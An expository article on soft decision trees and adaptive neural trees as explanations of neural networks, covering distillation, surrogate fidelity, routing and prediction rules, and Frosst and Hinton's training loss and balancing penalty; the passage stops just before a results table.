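# Soft decision trees and adaptive neural trees as explanations of neural networks

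## Decision trees, neural networks and the idea of distillation

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests to the input, with each result determining the next test. A neural network makes its prediction through layers of weighted sums. It often predicts better than a tree, but its individual predictions are much harder to explain. Two proposals combine these kinds of model. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree to imitate a neural network. Their tree is "soft" because each test sends an input down both branches with learned probabilities. Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Neural Trees*, built a neural network that grows in the shape of a tree. Whether such a tree explains a neural network, and if so which one, depends on how its makers trained it and what they meant to use it for.

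### Ordinary decision trees

The Iris data, a standard teaching set, contain four measurements of each of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, shows a tree for these data with only two tests. The first test, at the root, checks whether a flower's petal is at most 0.80 cm wide. If it is, the flower goes to a leaf, an end point that holds a prediction, in this case class 0. If the petal is wider, the flower goes to another inner node (any node that holds a test), which sends petals up to 1.75 cm wide to a leaf for class 1 and wider petals to a leaf for class 2. The tree therefore predicts class 1 for a petal 1.3 cm wide, and the full explanation is that the petal is wider than 0.80 cm but no wider than 1.75 cm. A leaf can also give a probability for each class, equal to that class's share of the training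 examples that reached the leaf.

Both tests use a single feature and have the form $x_i > k$. This is an axis-aligned split. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, worked with a more general test on a weighted sum of features, the oblique split:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i x_i + a_{d+1} > 0$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_d$ are the features and the $a$'s are learned coefficients. If only one feature has a nonzero coefficient, the test is axis-aligned. Where the true boundary between two classes is diagonal, axis-aligned splits can only approximate it with a staircase, while one oblique split may capture it. The oblique tree is then smaller, though Murthy and colleagues point out that it may hold more information in total, because each test is more complex. A reader can follow a weighted sum of four flower measurements, but a test on a 784-pixel image of a handwritten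 digit has 784 weights, which is much harder to follow. Soft decision trees like Frosst and Hinton's have the same problem because they use oblique splits.

Most algorithms grow a tree greedily. They place all the training examples at the root, score the candidate tests by how well each separates the classes, keep the best one, divide the examples accordingly and repeat the procedure on each part. One common score is

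$$G = \frac{n_{\text{left}}}{n} H_{\text{left}} + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n} H_{\text{right}}, \qquad H = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)$$

where $n$ counts examples and $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in a group. $H$, the Gini impurity, is zero when a group contains one class only. For the undivided Iris data it is 2/3. The test at 0.80 cm puts the 50 flowers of class 0 alone on the left ($H = 0$) and leaves an even mixture of the other two classes on the right ($H = 1/2$), so $G$ comes to 1/3.

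A greedy algorithm never revisits a choice, and the best first test may not belong to the best tree. Programmers accept this because finding the best tree overall is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. With oblique splits, even finding the best split at one node is hard. For $n$ examples and $d$ features, there are $n \cdot d$ distinct axis-aligned splits but up to $2^d \binom{n}{d}$ oblique ones. A dataset the size of Iris has 600 axis-aligned splits and up to about 324 million oblique ones. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree avoids this search because gradient descent adjusts all its tests at the same time.

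The lower nodes of a tree also have little data to learn from. Every test divides the examples, so the number needed to fill a tree doubles with each additional level, according to scikit-learn's documentation. A tree eight levels deep has up to 256 leaves. If 60,000 training images were spread evenly over them, each leaf would receive about 234, and an uneven spread would leave some with far fewer. A test based on only a few examples may overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the sample and fails on new inputs. Frosst and Hinton say that trees usually generalise worse than deep networks because the lower parts overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the depth. Trees are also unstable, and a small change to the data can produce a completely different tree. This instability is a more serious problem when a particular tree is used to describe something else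 than when it is used only for prediction.

### Why hidden units are hard to read

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below it, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The layers between input and output, called hidden layers, hold distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units represents a property of the input and each unit belongs to many patterns.

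It is possible to work out which inputs activate a unit in the first hidden layer, and how a unit in the last hidden layer affects the output. Frosst and Hinton say the difficulty is mainly with the units in between, which are activated by other hidden units and affect the output through other hidden units. A unit's effect also depends on the other units in its own layer. Suppose two hidden units have values $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0, a + b - 1)$. Changing $a$ from 0 to 1 makes no difference when $b$ is 0, but raises the result from 0 to 1 when $b$ is 1. In a real layer, the effect may depend on hundreds of other values.

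Frosst and Hinton add that a deep network can make reliable decisions by combining a very large number of weak regularities in its training data, and that nothing in the network distinguishes the genuine ones from those that arose by chance in the sample. They advise giving up on understanding a network's decisions through its individual hidden units, though this is a judgement and they ran no experiment on hidden units to support it. A tree's output, by contrast, depends on a short sequence of decisions, each made directly on the input.

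### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the output probabilities of another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the method under that name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Large models and ensembles predict well but need too much computation to serve many users, so the aim was to pass on the behaviour of the large model, called the teacher, to a small network, called the student. The method relies on viewing knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of weights. The student therefore need not have the same internal structure as the teacher, and it can be a tree.

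The teacher's output probabilities serve as soft targets. A carelessly written 3 is labelled "3" in the training data, like every other 3, but a teacher might give it a 70% probability of being a 3, 25% of being an 8 and 5% of being any other digit. This soft target shows that the image looks rather like an 8 and hardly at all like a 1. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that high probabilities for several classes suggest an image close to the boundary between them. Hinton and colleagues argue that each example provides more information with soft targets, and that the student can often learn from far fewer examples. That should help most where examples are scarce, as they are in the lower nodes of a tree.

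A confident teacher produces targets that are barely soft. For one image of a 2, the teacher may rate "3" at $10^{-6}$ and "7" at only $10^{-9}$, and for another image of a 2 the reverse. The difference shows which 2s look like 3s and which like 7s, but numbers this small have almost no influence on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore introduce a temperature $T$ into the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

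$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary output. In the first image, raising $T$ to 20 increases the probability of a 3 from a millionth of the probability of a 2 to about half of it, and the probability of a 7 from a billionth to a little over a third. The student trains at the same high temperature and afterwards runs at $T = 1$. Where true labels are available, a second term in the training objective rewards the student for matching them, usually with a considerably lower weight. A very small student, with 30 units in each of its two hidden layers, did best at lower temperatures, between 2.5 and 4, probably because it lacked the capacity to also learn the teacher's probabilities for the least likely classes.

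The gain from distillation can be large. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller network trained on the labels without regularisation (measures against overfitting) made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mostly because its bias for that class, a constant added to the score, was much too low. After they raised this constant, it missed only 14, recognising 98.6% of the 3s without having trained on any. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. The 98.6% is somewhat inflated, since they chose the size of the correction to suit the test set. The small network was also much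 like the large one, whereas a tree is a more restricted kind of model. Frosst and Hinton's distilled trees did better than trees trained directly on the data, but worse than the networks they were distilled from.

A teacher can also help a tree by labelling unlabelled inputs. Craven and Shavlik used this approach in the 1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, extracts an ordinary hard-split tree from a trained network. To choose the test at a node, TREPAN generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to that node and queries the network for their classes. In their experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split, however deep in the tree.

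### Surrogate or replacement

TREPAN's trees were meant to describe a network. Such a model is now called a surrogate, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines as a model trained to approximate a teacher while remaining interpretable in itself. The network stays in use, and people consult the tree to understand it. A tree can also replace the network, which then serves only as a training aid and may be discarded afterwards. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, made this distinction for the older literature on extracting rules from networks, between extraction *for* neural networks and extraction *using* them. People confuse the two uses partly because the training may look the same.

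A surrogate tree should be judged by its fidelity, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which it gives the same output as its teacher, and a replacement by its accuracy on the task itself. These measures conflict wherever the teacher is wrong. If the teacher classifies a 3 as an 8, a good surrogate must also output 8, because the reader wants to know about the teacher's errors, while a good replacement must output 3. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, follows Zhou in holding that there is no coherent halfway point between the two aims. He adds that a surrogate which generalises better than its network is an actively bad result, because it may hide the network's limitations.

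Measured results show why a tree's fidelity to its network should be distinguished from its accuracy. TREPAN's tree for a heart-disease data set agreed with its network on 94.1% of test cases and was correct on 81.8%. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that the gap can be wider for networks that predict a quantity instead of a class. Several surrogates with high fidelity to their network predicted worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data.

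Frosst and Hinton proposed using a soft decision tree in place of the neural network. "At test time, we use the decision tree as our model," they write, accepting that it may perform slightly worse than the network in return for decisions that people can follow. They also state that the tree mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way", so a path through the tree explains the tree's own decision. Using the tree to explain the network requires a further claim about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation gives the reasons on which a model's output really depends. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Faithfulness to the network hardly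 matters for Frosst and Hinton's stated purpose, since the network no longer makes the decisions, but it does matter if somebody keeps using the network and presents the tree as an explanation of it.

An adaptive neural tree normally has no teacher network to explain. Tanno and colleagues train theirs on labelled data to give the correct outputs as high a probability as possible, and each path from root to leaf is itself a neural network. Because the tree is not extracted from another model, there is no fidelity to measure. In one variant, they initialised a tree with the weights of a network they had already trained. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this tree reached an error of 6.72%, against 8.31% for the corresponding tree without that start. The earlier network supplied starting values but no targets for the tree to imitate. An adaptive neural tree can therefore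 at most explain itself, and because its paths contain hidden layers, part of that explanation has the same difficulty with hidden units that Frosst and Hinton wanted to avoid.

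## How a soft decision tree routes an input and predicts

Every inner node of Frosst and Hinton's tree applies an oblique split directly to the input, so the tree has no hidden units. The node converts the weighted sum of the input's features into two probabilities, one for each branch, instead of comparing it with a threshold.

### The soft split

Each inner node $i$ has a filter $\mathbf{w}_i$, a vector with one learned weight per feature, and a bias $b_i$, a learned constant. Frosst and Hinton define the probability of taking the right branch as

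$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and the left branch receives the remaining $1 - p_i(\mathbf{x})$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for large positive numbers, close to 0 for large negative ones and exactly 1/2 at zero. In an image of a digit, a bright pixel with a positive weight raises the probability of going right, and a bright pixel with a negative weight lowers it.

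A decision tree needs soft routing to be trained by gradient descent. With a hard threshold, a tiny change to a weight usually leaves every training example on the same path, so the error doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001), in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*, replaced the thresholds of an ordinary tree with sigmoids for this reason.

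Frosst and Hinton introduced the factor $\beta$, an inverse temperature, to avoid very soft decisions. It corresponds to $1/T$ in the softmax used for distillation, which reduces to the sigmoid when there are only two options. Raising $\beta$ makes the tree's splits sharper, whereas raising the temperature softens the teacher's targets. The table shows the probability of going right for four values of the score $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$.

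| Score | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 | above 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.88 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

Medina-Chico and colleagues describe a soft split as a band around the old threshold. An input inside the band goes down both branches in substantial proportions, and an input outside it goes almost entirely down one. If the band covers all scores that give each branch at least 5%, it runs from $-2.94/\beta$ to $2.94/\beta$. At $\beta = 20$, that is about $-0.15$ to $0.15$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the band vanishes and the split becomes hard, but at any finite $\beta$ an input with a score of zero is divided equally between the branches.

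Doubling a node's weights and bias has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Training can therefore sharpen or soften a split even when $\beta$ is fixed, so the softness of a trained tree cannot be determined from $\beta$ alone.

### Path probabilities and fixed leaves

The probability that an input reaches leaf $\ell$ is the product of the branch probabilities on the way there:

$$P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i \in R_\ell} p_i(\mathbf{x}) \prod_{i \in L_\ell} \big(1 - p_i(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

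Here $R_\ell$ contains the nodes where the path to $\ell$ turns right, and $L_\ell$ those where it turns left. If the root sends an input right with probability 0.7 and the next node sends it left with probability 0.8, the leaf they lead to has a path probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The path probabilities of all the leaves add up to 1. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) proves this using a walk that chooses a branch at random at every node, which must end at exactly one leaf.

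A path's probability is the product of the branch probabilities along it, so it can be low even when each branch is likely. In a tree eight levels deep, a path has a probability of only 0.43 if every branch on it has a probability of 0.9, and 0.92 if every branch has a probability of 0.99.

Because the path probabilities sum to 1, one leaf's probability can rise only if another's falls. İrsoy and Alpaydın (2014), in *Distributed Decision Trees*, removed this constraint by giving each node separate filters for its left and right branches, so that an input can go fully down both. On ten data sets with several classes, these trees were significantly more accurate than the alternatives on five and tied on the other five. However, a prediction may now combine any subset of the leaves, which brings back the distributed representation that makes neural networks hard to read.

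Each leaf of Frosst and Hinton's tree holds a probability distribution over the classes:

$$Q_k^{\ell} = \frac{\exp(\phi_k^{\ell})}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\phi_{k'}^{\ell})}$$

The $\phi$'s are learned parameters, one for each class. The input $\mathbf{x}$ does not appear in the formula, so a leaf gives the same distribution for every input that reaches it, and the input affects the prediction only through the filters. For MNIST, a tree eight levels deep has 255 filters with 200,175 parameters, including biases, while its 256 leaves have only 2,560.

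### From experts to bigots

Soft splits are much older than Frosst and Hinton's paper. In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, Jordan and Jacobs (1994) placed a small gating network at each inner node and an "expert" at each leaf. Each expert is a linear model that computes its own prediction from the input, and the gates determine how much each expert contributes to the output. Jordan and Jacobs used soft splits to reduce the overfitting that comes from dividing the data, since examples in one region also influence the parameters of neighbouring regions. They also noted that the size of a gate's weights controls how sharp its split is. The user had to choose the tree's shape beforehand.

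Suárez and Lutsko (1999), in *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, let the data determine the shape of the tree. They first grew a tree with CART, a standard greedy algorithm. They then replaced its all-or-nothing tests with partial membership and adjusted all the splits together by a rule similar to backpropagation, the usual way to compute a neural network's gradients. Tanno and colleagues classify these splits as axis-aligned, meaning that each test still used one feature. Suárez and Lutsko described the trees as "remaining easily interpretable". Two years later, in the paper with Medina-Chico, they accepted that some interpretability is lost, because no single leaf determines a prediction alone.

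In *Soft Decision Trees*, İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın (2012) grew a soft tree directly, one node at a time. Their algorithm replaces a leaf with an inner node and two new leaves, then trains the new filter and the two new leaf values by gradient descent while the rest of the tree stays fixed. If the error on separate validation data falls, the algorithm keeps the split and tries to split the new leaves. Otherwise the node remains a leaf. Random starting weights worked rather poorly, so they started each filter from the best axis-aligned hard split. Unlike in a hard tree, every training example affects every new split, though examples unlikely to reach the node have little influence.

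İrsoy and colleagues' soft trees improved on hard trees most clearly when predicting quantities. On ten such data sets, the soft trees always had fewer nodes, and on six they also had significantly lower error. On ten two-class problems, accuracy did not differ overall. The soft tree was more accurate on three and less accurate on two, including a spam data set where it reached 78.4% against the hard tree's 90.1%. Each leaf held a single number, which suits a quantity or a two-class problem but cannot represent a distribution over ten digits.

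Frosst and Hinton returned to a tree of fixed size and trained all its nodes together, but they replaced the experts with constants. An expert in Jordan and Jacobs's sense computes its output from the input, whereas Frosst and Hinton's leaf gives the same output for every input. They call such a leaf "a bigot who does not look at the data after training", and they named their model a hierarchical mixture of bigots. Constant leaves are easier to interpret. On MNIST, a reader who has followed a path to a linear expert still has 7,840 weights to interpret, while a constant leaf has ten probabilities.

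A soft tree with one inner node and two leaves, each giving all its probability to a different class, is exactly logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum. Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, compared soft trees of Frosst and Hinton's type with other models on seven clinical data sets, using the area under the curve, which is 1 if a model ranks every patient with the outcome above every patient without it. Soft trees with three levels averaged 0.87, ordinary trees of the same depth 0.83 and logistic regression 0.88. On these data, the soft tree's advantage over the ordinary tree may therefore come mostly from its weighted sums and little from its hierarchy.

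### Three ways to predict

Once every leaf has a path probability and a class distribution, there are three common ways to obtain a prediction.

The first is to average the distributions of all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities, so that class $k$ receives

$$\hat{y}_k(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x})\, Q_k^{\ell}$$

Another method uses only the distribution of the leaf with the highest path probability. A greedy walk instead starts at the root, takes the likelier branch at each node and uses the distribution of the leaf it reaches. Frosst and Hinton found the weighted average over all leaves marginally more accurate on test data than the most probable leaf, but they used the most probable leaf for the results in their paper because it is easier to explain. Tanno and colleagues use the greedy walk for single-path prediction in adaptive neural trees.

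These methods can give different answers for the same tree and input. Suppose a tree has two levels of inner nodes and four leaves. The root sends the input left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. The left node sends it to leaf A with probability 0.95 and to leaf B with probability 0.05, and the right node sends it to leaf C or D with equal probability. Leaf A gives class 1 a probability of 1, and the other three leaves give class 2 a probability of 1.

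| Leaf | Path probability | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 2 |
| C | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 2 |
| D | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 2 |

Leaf A is the most probable, so the most-probable-leaf rule predicts class 1. The average predicts class 2, with a probability of 0.62. The greedy walk goes right at the root and then reaches a tie between C and D, but both belong to class 2, so it also predicts class 2. Class 2 loses under the most-probable-leaf rule only because its probability is split between several leaves. This can happen in many ways in a tree with 256 leaves for ten digits.

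The greedy walk can also be the one rule that gives a different answer. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) gives an example from classification with a hierarchy of labels, where two branches have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The best label in the first branch has a probability of 0.51 within that branch, and the best in the second has 0.90. A greedy choice takes the first branch and ends at a label with a total probability of 0.2805, although the best label in the second branch has a total probability of 0.405. Because each label occurs only once in the hierarchy, the average would choose the same label as the most-probable-leaf rule.

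The two single-leaf rules can disagree only when no leaf has a path probability above 1/2. If a leaf does, it is the most probable leaf, and every branch on its path also has a probability above 1/2, so the greedy walk ends there too. In a tree eight levels deep, branch probabilities of 0.92 along the path are enough to give a leaf a path probability above 1/2. The average also chooses that leaf's class if the leaf's path probability multiplied by its probability for that class is above 1/2. Sharper splits can therefore remove a disagreement. If $\beta$ were ten times as high in the example with four leaves, the root would send about 0.98 of the probability to the right, leaf A's path probability would fall below 0.02, and all three rules would give class 2.

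Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, measured how often the three prediction rules agree. Their soft tree classifies photographs of 200 bird species, and its branch probabilities depend on how closely part of the photograph resembles a learned image patch. The most probable leaf gave the same class as the average on 99.9% of test photographs, and the greedy walk did so on 98.7%. Accuracy was 82.20% with the average, 82.19% with the most probable leaf and 82.07% with the greedy walk. But Nauta and colleagues had removed leaves with nearly uniform distributions, which left about one leaf per species and so little chance that several leaves would together outweigh the most probable one.

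Tanno and colleagues found larger differences between the two prediction rules when they switched off the transformers in their adaptive neural trees, which leaves soft trees with small networks as routers and linear classifiers at the leaves. In five of six image-classification set-ups, the greedy walk had a higher error than averaging over the leaves, by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. In the sixth, its error was lower, at 3.62% against 4.63%. The two rules must therefore have disagreed on at least 1% of the test images in every set-up, and possibly on many more, since some disagreements cancel out in the error rate.

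### What each rule requires a reader to follow

In a tree eight levels deep, a single-leaf prediction can be explained by eight filters, the direction taken at each and the leaf's distribution. An averaged prediction depends on all 255 filters and all 256 leaves. Some leaves may contribute almost nothing, but a reader needs to know the filters to see which ones. Frosst and Hinton call this an exponential increase in the complexity of the explanation, because each added level roughly doubles the number of nodes.

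Combining the leaves differently does not avoid the problem. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, averages the leaves' raw scores and then applies the softmax. This can change the prediction, since a leaf with extreme scores may outweigh a more probable leaf with moderate ones, but it still involves every node. Sampling paths helps only by reducing computation. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) describes a chip for predicting low blood sugar that averages the results of randomly chosen paths, because computing the exact average takes time exponential in the tree's depth. In the example with four leaves, a single random path would end at A 38% of the time, so the same input could receive different predictions on different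 runs.

The two single-leaf rules also differ in whether the path to the chosen leaf fully explains the prediction. Under the greedy walk it does, because changing a node off the path cannot change the prediction. The most-probable-leaf rule compares the chosen leaf with all the others, so nodes off the path can matter too. In the example, leaf A is chosen partly because the right node, which is not on A's path, divides its inputs evenly. If that node sent 0.7 to C, C would have a path probability of 0.42 and the prediction would change to class 2. The explanation for A also includes a left turn to which the root gave a probability of only 0.4. The list of filters that Frosst and Hinton offer as the explanation is therefore sufficient on its own only when the chosen leaf has a higher probability than every branch off its path, since no leaf on those branches can then have a higher probability.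 On the eight-level path with 0.9 at every node, the list is sufficient because the leaf has 0.43 and no branch off the path receives more than 0.1. Leaf A has only 0.38 while the root sends 0.6 right, so a reader also needs to know how the right node divides its share.

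## Training a soft decision tree to imitate a neural network

Frosst and Hinton first fit a neural network to the labelled data, then fit a soft tree to targets that include the network's predictions. The tree learns from the network only through these targets and uses none of the network's weights or hidden units.

### The procedure

The programmer first chooses the tree's depth, which fixes the number of filters and leaves throughout training. A deeper tree can represent more, but less data reaches each of its lower nodes. Frosst and Hinton found that soft trees usually begin to overfit with fewer total parameters than multilayer networks do. They chose a depth of 8 for MNIST.

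Each training image then needs a target distribution. For MNIST, this was a composite of the true label and the network's prediction. The simplest composite is a weighted average,

$$T_k = a\,y_k + (1 - a)\,q_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $q_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$, and $a$ is a proportion chosen beforehand. Frosst and Hinton state neither the proportion nor the temperature of the network's softmax, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to guess both.

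Mixing in the true labels can make the tree a less faithful explanation of the network. Suppose the network gives an image of a 3 probabilities of 0.6 for "8" and 0.4 for "3". If the true label and the network's output are weighted equally, the target becomes 0.7 for "3" and 0.3 for "8", so the tree is trained to disagree with the network. This suits a tree that will replace the network, but for a surrogate meant to explain it, the weight $a$ on the true labels should be 0.

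A network may also be nearly certain about the images it trained on, so its predictions for them are barely softer than hard labels. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019), which trains ordinary trees on soft labels, addresses this by calculating the labels with repeated five-fold cross-validation, in which a model labels only examples outside its own training set. Frosst and Hinton suggest enlarging the training set by having the network label unlabelled inputs or synthetic ones from a generative model, but they report no experiment with either.

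The last step is to train the tree by mini-batch gradient descent. The program computes the loss on a small batch of images, adjusts every filter, bias and leaf distribution slightly to reduce it, and repeats with the next batch. Because all the nodes change together, the root's filter can still adapt after the lower nodes have begun to specialise.

### The loss and its misprint

Frosst and Hinton describe their loss in words as the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target distribution, weighted by the leaf's path probability. Cross-entropy, $-\sum_k T_k \log Q_k$, measures how badly a distribution $Q$ predicts a target $T$. Their equation 3, however, reads

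$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -\log\Big(\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k T_k \log Q_k^{\ell}\Big)$$

This must be a misprint. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the large bracket holds a negative number (or zero, if every leaf is perfect), and a negative number has no real logarithm. Changing the sign inside the bracket doesn't repair the formula, because the loss would then fall as the cross-entropy rose and training would make the tree worse. Removing the outer logarithm gives the loss that the words describe:

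$$L_{\text{leaf}}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k T_k \log Q_k^{\ell}$$

An obvious alternative is to average the leaves first and then compare the averaged prediction with the target:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_k T_k \log \sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x})\, Q_k^{\ell}$$

The two losses can differ a great deal. Suppose an input reaches each of two leaves with probability 0.5, the leaves hold the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the target is (0.5, 0.5). Each leaf has a cross-entropy of $-0.5 \ln 0.9 - 0.5 \ln 0.1 = 1.204$, so the leaf loss is 1.204. The average of the two leaves is (0.5, 0.5), so the averaged loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$, the lowest value possible for this target. The leaf loss falls to 0.693 only if both leaves change to (0.5, 0.5).

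The leaf loss is never lower than the averaged loss, because the logarithm is concave. The two are equal when, for each class in the target, all the leaves that an input can reach give the same probability.

The gradients show why the leaf loss makes each leaf right on its own. For the leaf parameters $\phi_k^{\ell}$,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{leaf}}}{\partial \phi_k^{\ell}} = P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x})\,\big(Q_k^{\ell} - T_k\big)$$

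No other leaf's distribution appears in this expression. If the path probabilities stay fixed, training moves each leaf towards the average target of the training inputs, weighted by their probability of reaching that leaf. The corresponding gradient for the averaged loss contains the whole tree's prediction, so a leaf can remain wrong as long as other leaves compensate for it. Frosst and Hinton take their predictions from the most probable leaf alone, so they need each leaf to be right without the others.

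The leaf loss also favours decisive splits. Let $C_L$ and $C_R$ be the losses an input would have if node $i$ sent it entirely left or entirely right. The node's share of the loss is $P^i\,[\,p_i C_R + (1 - p_i) C_L\,]$, where $P^i$ is the probability of reaching the node, and its gradient with respect to the node's score $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$ is

$$\beta\, P^i\, p_i (1 - p_i)\,(C_R - C_L)$$

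If the right subtree predicts the target better, $C_R$ is smaller and gradient descent raises the probability of going right. For a single input, sending everything to the better branch works at least as well as any division between the two. With the averaged loss, dividing the input is sometimes better. In the example with two leaves, that loss is lowest when the input is divided equally.

Models that predict with all their leaves often use some form of averaged loss. One such model is the deep neural decision forest, a 2015 method that joins trees to a neural network. A project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives the forest's loss as the cross-entropy between the true label and the weighted average of the leaves. Yang averages the leaves' raw scores, applies the softmax and computes the cross-entropy with the label. In the example, this loss is also 0.693,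 because the two leaves' scores average to a tie.

Programmers who reimplemented Frosst and Hinton's method had to choose a loss themselves, and their public documentation doesn't mention the misprint. The description of *distill nn tree*, a TensorFlow implementation, includes the phrase "all details as stated in the paper", although no program could train on the loss as printed. TensorFlow code that benoitdescamps published in 2018 moves the logarithm inside each leaf and weights the result by path probability, with no comment on the change. For each leaf, it computes $-\log \sum_k T_k Q_k^{\ell}$, which equals the cross-entropy when the target is a single label but not when the target is soft. For a target of (0.7, 0.3), the best leaf is (1, 0) under this formula and (0.7, 0.3) under cross-entropy. Training with this formula would therefore discard most of what a teacher adds. The 2018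 code also computes each leaf's distribution from the input, so its leaves are experts in Jordan and Jacobs's sense.

### Keeping both branches in use

Gradient descent can leave a node stuck sending almost all the probability to one subtree. The factor $p_i(1 - p_i)$ in the node's gradient is 0.25 for an even split, but only about 0.01 when the node sends 99% of the probability to one side and about 0.001 at 99.9%. The neglected subtree also learns slowly, because its leaves have tiny path probabilities. It keeps predicting badly, so training doesn't shift more probability to it. Frosst and Hinton saw training stall on plateaus where one or more nodes sent almost everything to the same subtree.

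They added a penalty that encourages each node to use both subtrees equally. It depends on the average probability of going right, weighted by each input's probability of reaching the node:

$$\alpha_i = \sum_n v_n\, p_i(\mathbf{x}_n), \qquad v_n = \frac{P^i(\mathbf{x}_n)}{\sum_m P^i(\mathbf{x}_m)}, \qquad C = -\lambda \sum_{i} \big[\,0.5 \log \alpha_i + 0.5 \log(1 - \alpha_i)\,\big]$$

Here $v_n$ is the weight of input $\mathbf{x}_n$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each term is the cross-entropy between an even split and the node's actual split. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, a node's penalty is 0.693 for a 50/50 split, 1.204 for 90/10 and 2.308 for 99/1.

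The penalty can correct a node that sends almost every input the same way, even though the ordinary gradient there is close to zero. If the node sends every input right with the same probability $\alpha$, the slope of the penalty with respect to the node's score is $\lambda\beta(\alpha - 0.5)$. The small factor $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$ cancels out, so at $\alpha = 0.99$ the penalty still pushes the node back towards the middle with a strength of $0.49\lambda\beta$. This cancellation doesn't happen when a node already separates its inputs sharply. If it sends nine tenths of them almost fully right and one tenth almost fully left, every input lies on a flat part of the sigmoid, and the penalty can hardly change the split.

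Because the penalty uses an average, it does not distinguish decisive nodes from indecisive ones. The penalty is 0.693 for a node that sends half its inputs fully right and the other half fully left, and it is also 0.693 for a node that divides every input equally.

An even split is a reasonable aim near the root but often a poor one further down. A node just above the leaves may handle only 3s and 8s, with many more of one than the other, and forcing an even split would hurt accuracy. Frosst and Hinton therefore made the penalty proportional to $2^{-d}$, where $d$ is the node's depth. With the root at depth 0, there are $2^d$ nodes at depth $d$, so every level has the same total weight. Without the decay, the lowest 128 inner nodes of an eight-level tree would have about half of the total weight.

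$\alpha_i$ is also hard to measure at the lower nodes. A node at depth 7 receives on average the equivalent of one image from a batch of 128, so its $\alpha_i$ would vary widely from batch to batch. Frosst and Hinton replaced the single-batch value with a running average over recent batches, with a time window that grows exponentially with depth. They say that the decay and the longer windows together gave much better test accuracy, but they give no figures.

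*POETREE* (2022), which uses soft trees to learn decision policies, did not find that the penalty significantly affected optimisation. It kept the penalty, with the $2^{-d}$ factor, because of Frosst and Hinton's good results. The running averages also complicate the programming. According to the documentation of *distill nn tree*, they make training depend on the batch size, which has to divide the training set exactly.

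### The results of 2017 and later comparisons

Frosst and Hinton presented the method at a 2017 workshop on comprehensibility and explanation in AI. Besides MNIST, they used two data sets from a public repository. Connect4 contains positions from the board game, each labeled with the game's final outcome (a win for either player or a tie), and Letter contains numerical attributes of capital letters. The table shows accuracy on test data.

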